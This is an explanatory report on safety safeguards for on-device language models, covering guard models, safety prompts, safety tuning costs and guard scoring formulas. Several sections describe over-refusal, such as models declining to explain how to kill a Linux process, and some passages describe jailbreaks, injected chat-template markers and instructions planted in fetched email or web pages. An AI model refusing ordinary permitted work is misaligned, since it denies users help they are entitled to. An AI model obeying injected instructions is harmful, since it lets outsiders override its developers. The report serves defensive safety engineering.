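# Guard Models and System-Level Safeguards in Place of Safety Tuning for On-Device Language Models

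## The parts of an on-device assistant where a safety policy can be placed

An on-device language model is a text-generating neural network that runs on the processor of a phone or laptop instead of in a data center. Apple builds one into its operating systems to power its Apple Intelligence features, and Google's equivalent for Android is Gemini Nano. Such models summarize messages, suggest replies and rewrite drafts without sending the text to a server. They typically have 1 to 4 billion parameters, the numerical weights adjusted in training. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, puts large server models at hundreds of billions.

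Any company that ships an on-device language model needs a policy on what the model should not write, such as instructions for a bomb or encouragement to self-harm. The company can put this policy in the generator, the model that writes the text the user sees. Safety tuning does this through further training, which changes the generator's weights so that it refuses harmful requests or softens its answers. The company can also put the policy outside the generator, in a system-level safeguard such as a system prompt, a word list, an operating-system rule or a guard model. A guard model is a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe.

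In one design, the developer trains the generator to follow instructions, gives it little or no refusal training, and relies on the safeguards around it to enforce the policy. The generator keeps any ability that refusal training would have taken away, and the developer can revise the policy without retraining it. But the device needs memory and computing time for a second model. The guard also blocks some harmless requests and misses harms that nobody listed for it, and anyone who bypasses or removes it can use a generator that does little to resist harmful requests.

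Neither Apple nor Google has replaced safety training entirely with separate safeguards. When Apple introduced its third generation of models in June 2026, it described both safety training and separate guardrail models. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes safety training in Google's model, along with filters on its input and output. Replacing safety tuning is therefore a matter of degree, and the practical question is how much of the safety policy each layer enforces.

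### One request from prompt to screen

Apple's talk uses a diary app as its example. Before the user types anything, the developer has written a system prompt (Apple calls it "instructions") telling the model to help people write diary entries by asking about their day. The developer can add a safety policy to this prompt as plain text, such as a sentence telling the model to respond to negative entries with empathy. Apple trained its model to obey instructions over user prompts, though the speaker concedes that this is "not bulletproof". A system prompt can influence what the model generates but can't enforce a policy. The app's design can do more, because a developer who offers a menu of built-in prompts instead of a free text box controls everything that reaches the model.

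When the user types that today was rough, an input check labels the text before the generator runs. In Apple's framework, the check also covers the developer's instructions and the model's calls to outside tools. If the check finds harmful content, the request ends.

Otherwise the generator writes a response. Safety tuning acts only at this step. A tuned generator may write a refusal, a response that declines the request. An output check then labels what the generator wrote, so it can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent. The display is the last step. When a guardrail blocks something, Apple's framework returns an error to the app, and the developer decides whether the app shows an alert, suggests an alternative or, if the user never asked for the feature to run, shows nothing. The developer can also add app-specific controls at this step, such as an allergy warning beside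 generated food ideas.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe a similar path around small models but add two decisions between the input check and the generator. The first selects a handling policy, so that a message suggesting self-harm risk adds an extra instruction. The second determines whether the retrieved documents support the answer well enough. They point out that each decision can affect only what is still undecided when the system makes it. An input check can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but only an output check can examine the answer, and by then the device has already done that computation.

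Measurements by Zhou and colleagues support this. They ran 400 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test set with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as the generator. The full system let 0.25% of the attacks succeed and took an average of 297 milliseconds per request. Without the input check, 6.75% succeeded and the average time rose to 4,008 milliseconds, because requests that the check would have rejected went on to generation and further checking. Removing only the output check changed nothing, but this result reflects HarmBench more than the value of output checks, because most HarmBench prompts are obviously harmful. In a separate test, the system logged the input check's verdicts without acting on them, and the share of harmful requests it intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

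Apple's speaker compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The comparison is fair as long as the layers fail for different reasons. A request in a language that both the guard and the generator handle badly may get past every layer.

### The guarded system as a formula

A generator together with the guard model that decides whether its output is shown makes a guarded system. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, write it as a probability model. Let x stand for the user's prompt and y for a response. The generator is p(y | x), the probability that it writes y when given x. The guard is p(safe | x, y), the probability it assigns to the label "safe" after reading prompt and response together. The system draws a y from the generator. The user receives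 that y if the guard labels it safe, and otherwise receives a fixed refusal along the lines of "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter." Hence, for any response y other than the refusal itself:

Probability that the user receives y = p(y | x) × p(safe | x, y)

Probability that the guard substitutes the refusal = the sum, over all possible y, of p(y | x) × (1 − p(safe | x, y))

Some invented numbers show how the two parts combine. Suppose that for one prompt the generator writes a harmless answer 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, and that the guard passes 95% of the harmless answers and 20% of the harmful ones. The user then sees the harmless answer 85.5% of the time, the harmful one 2% of the time, and the refusal 12.5% of the time. More than a third of those refusals replace an answer that was fine. (Many deployed guards turn the probability into a plain yes or no by comparing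 it with a threshold, 0.5 for example, which changes the arithmetic but not the structure.)

A guard preserves capability in the sense that it doesn't change p(y | x), so any answer that passes is exactly what the generator would have written without it. But the system can output only y or the refusal, so it cannot answer just the harmless half of a mixed question or decline tactfully, as a tuned generator can. Alfarra and colleagues sketch an extension in which the guard picks among several labels, each with its own response, such as rewriting a mildly toxic answer, but their experiments use the two-way version.

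They also measured the extra computation and memory this arrangement needs. They placed Llama Guard 3-1B around a Llama 3 model of about the same size, 1 billion parameters. The share of responses to HarmBench prompts judged safe rose from 71% to 99%. Generating each token, or word fragment, took 4.6 billion arithmetic operations instead of 2.1 billion, and memory use doubled. The first word also reaches the screen later, because this guard waits for the complete response. The judge was a larger Llama Guard, so the 99% would not reflect blind spots common to the family. It would not reflect overblocking either, because a guard that rejected every response would have scored 100%.

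### Counting a guard's mistakes

A fuller account of a guard needs harmless requests in the test as well. The counts below are invented.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), here 71%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

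Precision and F1, unlike recall and the false positive rate, depend on the share of harmful requests in the test. If the same guard screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 harmful requests but now flags 495 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 14%. Most people who talk to a phone assistant presumably want nothing harmful, so a guard with a respectable F1 on a balanced test can still be wrong most of the time when it intervenes.

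Users experience this kind of error as over-refusal, in which the system refuses or blocks a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb. Safety tuning also causes over-refusal, so replacing it with a guard only changes where the error arises. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer complains that the guardrail blocks a request because of a harmless sporting name.

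Zhou and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of the two layers. They gave 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts to Qwen3-4B with only its trained-in refusals, and then to the same model inside their full set of checks. The model alone stopped 69.0% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the benign ones. With the checks, those figures rose to 88.0% and 10.5%, which means 38 more harmful prompts and 18 more benign ones were stopped. F1 rose from about 81% to 89%, but whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the app is for. A wrapper does not always add protection. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, wrapped around the same model, stopped only 52.0% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the model stopped alone.

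### What safety tuning costs a small model

The case for moving policy out of the weights starts from the alignment tax, the loss of capability caused by training a model to be safe or to follow preferences. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) adds that the comparison should hold the level of safety fixed, since developers can always reduce the loss by making the model less safe.

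Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference. Each step of safety training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces error on safety examples. The same weights support arithmetic and factual recall, so a step that improves refusals can make both worse. Sun and colleagues list poor data and badly calibrated refusals among the other causes. A guard model avoids this interference because training it changes only its own weights.

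Early work found that small models suffer more from alignment, which seems natural because they have less capacity to spare. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), simply placing a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior before the task made smaller models perform noticeably worse, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models on human judgments of helpfulness and harm. The small models had "severe 'alignment taxes'", meaning their performance fell, while the 13 and 52 billion parameter models improved on tests given without worked examples.

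Those small models are several generations old, and newer evidence shows smaller losses. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave extra refusal training to three models small enough to fit on a phone. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 70.19% to 66.22% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while its failure rate against one collection of disguised harmful requests fell from 32.50% to 12.73%. Qwen2.5 1.5B, half the size, lost less than a point on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and about two points on a test of common sense. All three models had already been through their makers' instruction training, so these figures measure only the effect of additional refusal training. They fit poorly with Shi and colleagues' own statement that limited capacity makes extensive refusal training impractical, because the smallest model did not lose the most. Their alternative training method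 kept Llama within half a point of its original mathematics score.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) also suggests that the training recipe matters more than model size. It measures a different drawback, how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than benign ones, and finds no reliable relation to parameter count across 17 models. Later stages of training did increase the gap. Canale, reviewing the literature on size, notes that most comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family. On this evidence, the limited capacity of a phone model is a reason to use refusal training sparingly, but only a weak reason to leave it out.

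### Memory, context and the absent server

Even so, a four-point loss matters more in a small model than in a server model, because the small model is less capable to begin with. Apple warns developers not to use its 3-billion-parameter model as a calculator, as a source of facts, or to write code.

Hardware limits, however, weigh against using a guard model. A phone's active memory is so scarce that Apple's largest on-device model keeps its 20 billion parameters in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A guard has to share that memory with the generator and every open app, and the computation it adds to each request drains the battery. The 1-billion-parameter pairing that Alfarra and colleagues measured is close to the worst case because the guard was as large as the generator. The same guard would add proportionally less to a 3-billion-parameter generator.

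Writing the policy into the system prompt avoids a second model but takes up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note updated in March 2026, gives the limit as 4,096 tokens, roughly 12,000 to 16,000 characters of English. The developer's instructions, the user's prompts and the model's answers all share this space, so a policy of 1,000 tokens would use about a quarter of it. Apple advises against putting large amounts of policy in the instructions, partly because long instructions may lower the quality of the responses.

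The operator of a cloud service can watch the traffic, notice a new attack spreading and change a filter the same day, and no component on the phone replaces this safeguard. On Android, as Zhang and Couque explain, the system service that runs Gemini Nano cannot reach the internet directly and stores no record of a request or its result once processing ends. This protects privacy, but it also means that someone may try many phrasings of the same harmful request without any operator seeing them. Zhou and colleagues observe that local deployment shifts responsibility for safety from the model's provider to the developer who deploys it, and that developer may know little about the model. In a 2026 forum thread, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer confirms that the model changes with operating-system updates and that an app can't keep an older version or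 check which one it is running. A developer who has tuned a word list or a classifier to one model may therefore find that the next update has replaced that model.

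## Safety instructions in the system prompt

The lightest system-level safeguard is a safety prompt, a few sentences in the system prompt that tell the generator what to avoid.

### How added text changes the next word

The generator draws each token from probabilities that depend on all the preceding text, so adding a system prompt s changes the distribution of responses y to a request x from p(y | x) to p(y | s, x). Unlike a guard model, the prompt can change what the generator writes, even for harmless requests.

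Suppose that, for a harmful question, a model scores a first word that begins a refusal 2 points below one that begins an answer, so it refuses about 12% of the time. A safety prompt that raises the refusal score by 3 points would increase that to 73%. For a harmless question where the refusal score starts 6 points below the answer score, the same rise would increase refusals from 0.2% to 4.7%. The rest of the response usually follows from the first word, but not always. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that testers of early versions of Meta's Llama 2 model saw answers that called the requested content inappropriate and then supplied it.

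Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, looked for this shift in eight 7-billion-parameter chat models. They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to capture someone against their will and how to capture precious moments on a family trip. For each question, they recorded the model's hidden state at the last input token, the list of numbers from which it computes next-token scores, and plotted the states in two dimensions. Adding a safety prompt should move the harmful and harmless points apart if it helps the model recognize harm. It should move both groups in the same direction if the model already recognizes harm and the prompt only makes it more likely to refuse.

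The plots supported the second explanation. Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups without any safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. All three prompts in the experiment moved the points in similar directions, partly toward the region where the models refused more often. (Zheng and colleagues then replaced the words of the prompt with trainable numbers, a technique that a later section covers.)

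The benefits and side effects of a safety prompt depended on how much safety tuning a model already had. OpenChat-3.5, which had not gone through extensive safety training, complied with 67% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 12% with Llama 2's official one, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0% to 2%. Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful questions with or without the prompt, but the prompt raised its refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%. On 100 ordinary instructions, the prompt also lowered the share of Llama 2's answers that beat an older OpenAI model's from 66% to 47%. A lightly tuned model therefore has the most to gain from a safety prompt, but the gain is unreliable. The first version of Mistral 7B still complied with 55% of the harmful questions under a shortened version of the same prompt.

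### The default prompts of 2023

Meta's default prompt for Llama 2, which *JailbreakBench* (2024) reprints, is about 80 words long. It tells the model to be helpful and safe, lists kinds of content to avoid, such as racist or illegal material, and tells it not to share false information when it does not know an answer. Mistral recommended a shorter prompt for its 7-billion-parameter model, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth."

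*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in the test. The prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 6.84 to 6.58, and Llama 2's prompt lowered it to 6.38. But when Zheng and colleagues used Mistral's prompt with the first version of the model, it complied with 31% of their harmful questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question, which may explain part of the difference.

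Jiang and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 how to kill a Linux process. The model declined on ethical grounds with its default prompt but answered correctly without it. According to a copy of Meta's update notes on the Chinese platform OpenI, the company later recommended no longer using the prompt by default because of such false refusals, and advised developers to keep using safety classifiers. In that respect, Meta shifted some of the policy from the prompt to a separate model, although Llama 2 kept its safety tuning.

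Meta had also used safety prompts in that tuning. In a method called context distillation, it generated answers with a safety prompt in place and then trained the model to produce the same answers without the prompt. Meta applied this only to adversarial requests, because on helpful ones it led to more false refusals. Even on adversarial requests, the model sometimes overemphasized the prompt and gave vague answers. Prompts tailored to a category of harm, with a template for the reply, produced safer answers than a generic prompt. This favors a design like SAFESHIELD's, in which the system adds a special instruction only after an input check flags a particular risk.

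A system prompt can reduce refusals as easily as it can increase them, and the advice changed direction for Llama 4. *Suggested System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of Meta's template, recommends using a system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

### More refusals without better judgment

Measurements from 2026 put numbers on this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrowed a method that psychologists use to separate how well a person tells two things apart from how readily the person says yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

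Discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, ranging from "Be safety-first when responding" to detailed rules with a default for uncertain cases. Under each prompt, ten open models responded to 850 requests and three proprietary models responded to 28 to 30. The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 with prompts that put answering first, and every model had a lower criterion with the refusal-first prompts. Discriminability (d′) changed much less, and not consistently. More detailed wording lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain.

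The smallest of the 13 models, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, had a d′ of 2.11. If its criterion moved from the higher of those two averages to the lower, it would refuse 77% of unsafe requests instead of 69%, and 8.7% of safe ones instead of 5.4%. To refuse more unsafe requests without also refusing more safe ones, a developer needs a higher d′, which depended far more on the choice of model than on the prompt.

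These figures rest on an automated judge's labels, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample of 105 responses. The figures also group together all responses other than refusals, so they don't show that prompts can increase clarifying questions and offers of safe alternatives, neither of which a guard with one fixed refusal provides. Instructions to ask about unclear requests raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and instructions to offer safe alternatives raised the share of those offers from 2.8% to 6.8%.

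*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A safety prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, d′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while the criterion fell by almost half a point. A version of the model trained on the desired refusals wrongly refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of safe requests, depending on the prompt, and complied with almost no harmful requests in a separate test. These results suggest that training can improve a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones much more than a prompt can.

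Results elsewhere vary by model. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a safety prompt made Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, refuse 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test, while its benefits on harmful requests were limited and inconsistent. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety prompt made three models safer against harmful requests scattered through long texts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer harmless requests with the prompt (1.7%) than without it (3.3%).

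### Evidence from phone-sized models

There is little evidence for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested no model smaller than 4 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues used 7 billion. No study seems to have measured harmful compliance, over-refusal and task scores in a single model of 1 to 3 billion parameters with and without the same safety prompt.

The closest evidence comes from rules of format and style. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English. Given one rule at a time, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. The researchers then put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, and compared the result with a control in which both rules were in the user's message.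 The difference measures how much extra authority a rule gains from being in the system prompt.

In Google's open Gemma 4 family, that difference was +0.45 for the model with 31 billion parameters, +0.19 for the smaller E4B and −0.03 for E2B, which has about 2 billion effective parameters. E2B could follow the rules, but placing a rule in the system prompt gave it no extra priority. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters followed the system's rule less often than the control predicted. Results may also differ for safety rules, because a safety-tuned generator's training reinforces an instruction such as "do not explain how to make weapons", while a lightly tuned generator depends mainly on the prompt.

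The wording of the system prompt and the user's message also matters. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's performance on a language-detection task collapsed when forceful user instructions contradicted a mildly worded system prompt. Training the model to respect the order of authority kept its performance stable. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested stronger system prompt wording, an option for developers who cannot retrain, on 32 model configurations, most of them too large for a phone. Average compliance with system rules under direct challenge rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. The average was 85.0% when the prompt also dictated the exact refusal, but a model then had to produce that refusal to pass.

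The models kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time but obeyed a blanket ban on using tools only 53.2% of the time. They also resisted conflicting instructions less often when these arrived in material fetched with a tool, such as an email or a web page, than when the user gave them directly. For the open-weight models, the rates were 55.5% and 78.6%. The lower rate is the relevant one for a phone assistant that summarizes email, because it regularly reads text written by strangers.

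### Apple's instructions and its exposed prompts

In Apple's framework, a developer's instructions apply to every later turn of the session. In Apple's example, a developer instructs the model to write scary stories for teenagers, and the model responds to a later request for a poem about bagels with a spooky poem. Prompts follow the instructions and may contain whatever the user types. Apple tells developers never to put user input or other untrusted content in the instructions, because the model is trained to prioritize instructions over prompts. An app that pasted a user's profile into its instructions would let the user write rules for the model. A safer compromise is to place the user's words inside a prompt written by the developer.

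Chat models generally rely on special markers and training to maintain this separation. The model receives one sequence of tokens, in which the markers show who supplied each part. According to Meta's update notes for Llama 2, the sample scripts built this sequence by joining strings, so a user could type the markers and pass off a message as a system instruction. Meta recommended stripping the markers from user input.

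In August 2024, a Reddit user found what looked like prompts for Apple Intelligence in a system folder of the macOS 15.1 beta. According to *Apple’s Hidden AI Prompts* (Tsai), the folder held 29 metadata files, several with instructions in plain English. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) reproduces two of the prompts. The first, for replies in Mail, gives the model a draft and some questions and answers, and tells it to work the answers into a reply of at most 50 words. It ends, "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." The second, which appears to belong to a safety filter for image generation, tells a model to label a request for a picture as Safe or Unsafe on the first line and, if unsafe, to list the violated categories on the second, choosing from 12 that include drugs, gore, self-harm and weapons.

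A small model can probably follow some of these instructions. Apple says its model responds well to requests for a given length, such as "in three sentences", and an app can count the words afterwards. Other files included an instruction to output only valid JSON, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that even their smallest model reliably followed single rules of this kind. Apple's framework also offers guided generation, which controls the structure of the output, so developers don't have to rely on the instruction alone.

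"Do not hallucinate" is different because the model would have to detect which of its statements are false. Apple's speaker shows an example in which the model describes a plain bagel as covered in toppings. The model presumably had no sign that this was an error, and the instruction would not have given it one. Apple advises developers to put verified facts in the prompt and check the output. In a related test, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that telling models to follow instructions better did not improve how well they followed them. One commenter whom Tsai quotes argues that the phrase is still worth including if it improves results on average. It might do so for the mail feature, where the model has the source text and could at least avoid adding a meeting time that nobody mentioned. Apple has not published a comparison of results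 with and without the instruction.

The image filter requires a judgment that a model can make from the text in front of it, but the prompt names its categories without defining them. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar prompted classifier, using Mistral 7B, on their own balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts. It passed 95.6% of the acceptable prompts, and 99.4% of everything it passed was acceptable. That is a good result for a model with no special training as a guard, though Mistral 7B is more than twice the size of Apple's model. On a phone, such a filter takes little extra memory because the generator's own weights can do the classifying. Willison expected people to trick Apple's filter easily, since the text it judges can contain instructions. He also noted that Apple may pair such prompts with adapters, small sets of added weights trained for one task, in which case the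 prompt is only part of the filter.

### The space a safety prompt takes up

A safety prompt of 300 tokens, roughly 900 to 1,200 characters of English, takes up 7.3% of Apple's 4,096-token context window. llama.cpp, a program for running open models on a laptop, has the same default window, according to the manual page that Debian publishes. The loss hardly matters in a short chat, but it can matter a good deal when summarizing a long document. A 3,500-token document leaves 596 tokens for everything else, and the safety prompt cuts that to 296.

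Mistral's 26-word prompt takes up far less room, but it leaves almost every decision to the model. Detailed rules with a default for uncertain cases are longer and, on Gupta and Tanwisuth's figures, mostly make the model more likely to refuse. They are a poor use of a small context window unless the developer wants that effect. Rules about how to respond, such as Apple's sentence about meeting negative diary entries with empathy, use the space better because no filter can set the tone of an answer.

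### Searching for the best combination of prompts and filters

Developers usually choose their prompts and filters by hand. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) searched systematically instead. The study used four safety snippets, two against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and two against malware, and combined them in all 16 possible ways. It paired each combination with three filter settings to make 48 configurations, all using an unchanged Mistral 7B, and tested each configuration on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

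The snippets alone had almost no effect on attack success. With no snippets and the filter off, attacks succeeded 48% of the time for malware and 98% for jailbreaks. Across all 16 snippet combinations with the filter off, malware success ranged from 44% to 60% and jailbreak success from 96% to 100%. With 50 prompts per test, the margin of error covers most of that spread. Turning the filter on lowered jailbreak success to between 88% and 94%.

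Those figures probably reflect the classifier more than the safeguards, because the same classifier served as both filter and judge. The "mild" setting replaced an answer with a stock refusal when the classifier put the probability of harm at 50% or more. If the judge used the same cutoff, no surviving answer could count as harmful, so the 90% success rate typical of that setting would consist of stock refusals that the classifier flagged because of the jailbreak text beside them. The classifier also flagged 42% of the unfiltered exchanges that began with a harmless prompt. Despite its name, the "strict" setting blocked less than the mild one, because it replaced an answer only at 80% or more.

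The search method is more useful than the scores. The optimization program Optuna tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on the full sets. This search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. A developer whose on-device model changes with operating-system updates could rerun such a search after each update, provided that a different model or a person judged the answers and the score counted refusals of harmless requests.

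## How a guard model classifies prompts and responses

The filter in Abdulkadir's experiments replaced an answer when a classifier's estimate of harm reached a cutoff. Most current guard models are language models, and they produce such an estimate when they predict the next token.

### One Llama Guard call

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to label conversations instead of continuing them. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input template with four parts. The first part states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the harm taxonomy, a numbered list of categories with a plain-text description of each. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.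 The third part is the conversation, and the fourth gives instructions for the format of the answer.

In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The guard outputs only "safe" when it checks the user's message. When it checks the assistant's reply, it outputs "unsafe" on the first line and "O3", the code for criminal planning in that template, on the second. If a text violates several categories, the second line lists all their codes.

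The codes refer to whatever category list is in the template. During training, Inan and colleagues shuffled the numbering and sometimes deleted categories. When they deleted every category that an example violated, they changed that example's label to "safe". This trains the guard to apply the list it receives, which is the basis for custom policies, covered in a later section.

The score comes from the first word of the answer. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each one token, and before the guard writes anything it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Let z(safe) and z(unsafe) be the logits of these two. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual formula for turning them into a probability:

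P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the gap between the two logits. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If the logit for "unsafe" is 0.5 higher, it is 62%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The system blocks the text if the probability is at or above a threshold. A threshold of 50% is equivalent to choosing the word with the higher logit. An app that needs only this decision can stop the model after one token. The category codes take a few more tokens, but are useful if the app responds differently to different harms, for example by showing a helpline number for self-harm.

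### ShieldGemma's yes-or-no question

Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, answers a narrower question. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, use a template that contains the user's prompt, the chatbot's response if that is what needs checking, and one policy, such as a definition of hate speech that the text must not violate. It then asks whether the text violates the policy, and the answer must start with "Yes" or "No". The score is:

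P(violation) = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token. Raising T or α moves the score toward 50%. Zeng and colleagues used T = 1 and α = 0 for their published results, which makes the formula equivalent to Llama Guard's, with "Yes" in place of "unsafe".

The model was trained on six harm types: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and profanity. It scores the text against each policy separately, and the highest score is used when a single verdict is needed. Separate scores let a developer set a different threshold for each harm, such as a low one for sexual material in a children's app, but checking for several harms takes several queries, while Llama Guard takes one.

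The training data is mostly synthetic. Google's Gemini models generated about 100,000 prompts and prompt-response pairs covering combinations of topics, harm types and uses, and another 20,000 that were more varied or more difficult. Zeng and colleagues added 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset. From this pool they selected 15,000, mainly cases where an earlier model's classification was uncertain, and three people labeled each one. The researchers used 10,500 of these for training, along with copies in which they had swapped terms for gender, ethnicity or religion so that the guard would treat groups alike.

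ShieldGemma comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the differences in accuracy are small. On Google's test prompts, the F1 scores were 82.5%, 82.8% and 83.0%. On ToxicChat, a set of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, they were 70.4%, 69.4% and 72.9%. These are best-case figures, because each uses the threshold that gave the highest F1. The larger models did slightly better on outside test sets with unfamiliar harms and styles of text.

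Only the 2-billion-parameter version is realistic for a phone. Its weights would take about 4 GB at 16 bits each, or 1 GB at 4 bits. The 9-billion-parameter version might run on a well-equipped laptop, but it would be three times the size of a generator like Apple's.

Newer guards outperform all three. In the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest ShieldGemma has an F1 of 57.3% on HarmBench prompts, compared with 99.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. One likely reason is that HarmBench includes requests for help with hacking, which ShieldGemma's six policies do not mention.

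### What prompt checks and response checks catch

A prompt check looks for harmful requests, and a response check looks for harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives examples where only the prompt or only the response is harmful. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but the response may be a refusal or an explanation of how investigators study fires. A question about a pesticide's toxicity is harmless, but after several paragraphs the answer may turn into instructions for making the pesticide. A prompt check would block the first exchange, even though the response is harmless, and allow the second.

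A prompt check is more useful when the generator has had little safety tuning, because such a generator would answer more of the flagged requests and leave the response check to catch the harmful text. When the generator is heavily tuned, the prompt check mainly saves computation, since the generator would have refused many of those requests anyway.

Prompts are also harder to label consistently. The Qwen team found that public test sets disagree more about prompts than about responses, and suggests that the test sets were designed with different systems in mind. Some systems let borderline prompts through because the model is expected to respond safely, while others block them. A developer with a reliable response check can let borderline prompts through.

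A response check usually needs the prompt as context, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for. But a guard that sees the prompt can judge it alone and ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The first version of their guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, which a guard that judged the responses would occasionally do, so it was evidently deciding from the prompt.

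This happens because nearly 98% of the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard got little training in detecting a change partway through. Lenin and colleagues first tried relabeling about 19,000 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. They had more success with 106,043 new responses that paired every safe answer with a harmful one to the same prompt. Without such a correction, a response check largely repeats the prompt check's mistakes and adds little protection.

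### Checking a response while it is still being written

Chat apps usually display text as the generator produces it. If the guard can only classify a complete response, the app must either hold the text back or retract something the user has already read. The app could instead submit the growing text every 32 tokens, but the guard would then reprocess all the earlier text at each check. For a 320-token response, it would run ten checks and process 1,760 tokens in total.

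Qwen3Guard comes in two forms, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its labels as text, like Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses small classifiers attached to the model's last layer to label each response token as it arrives, reusing the computation from earlier tokens. It flags a response only when the classifiers label two tokens in a row as a problem.

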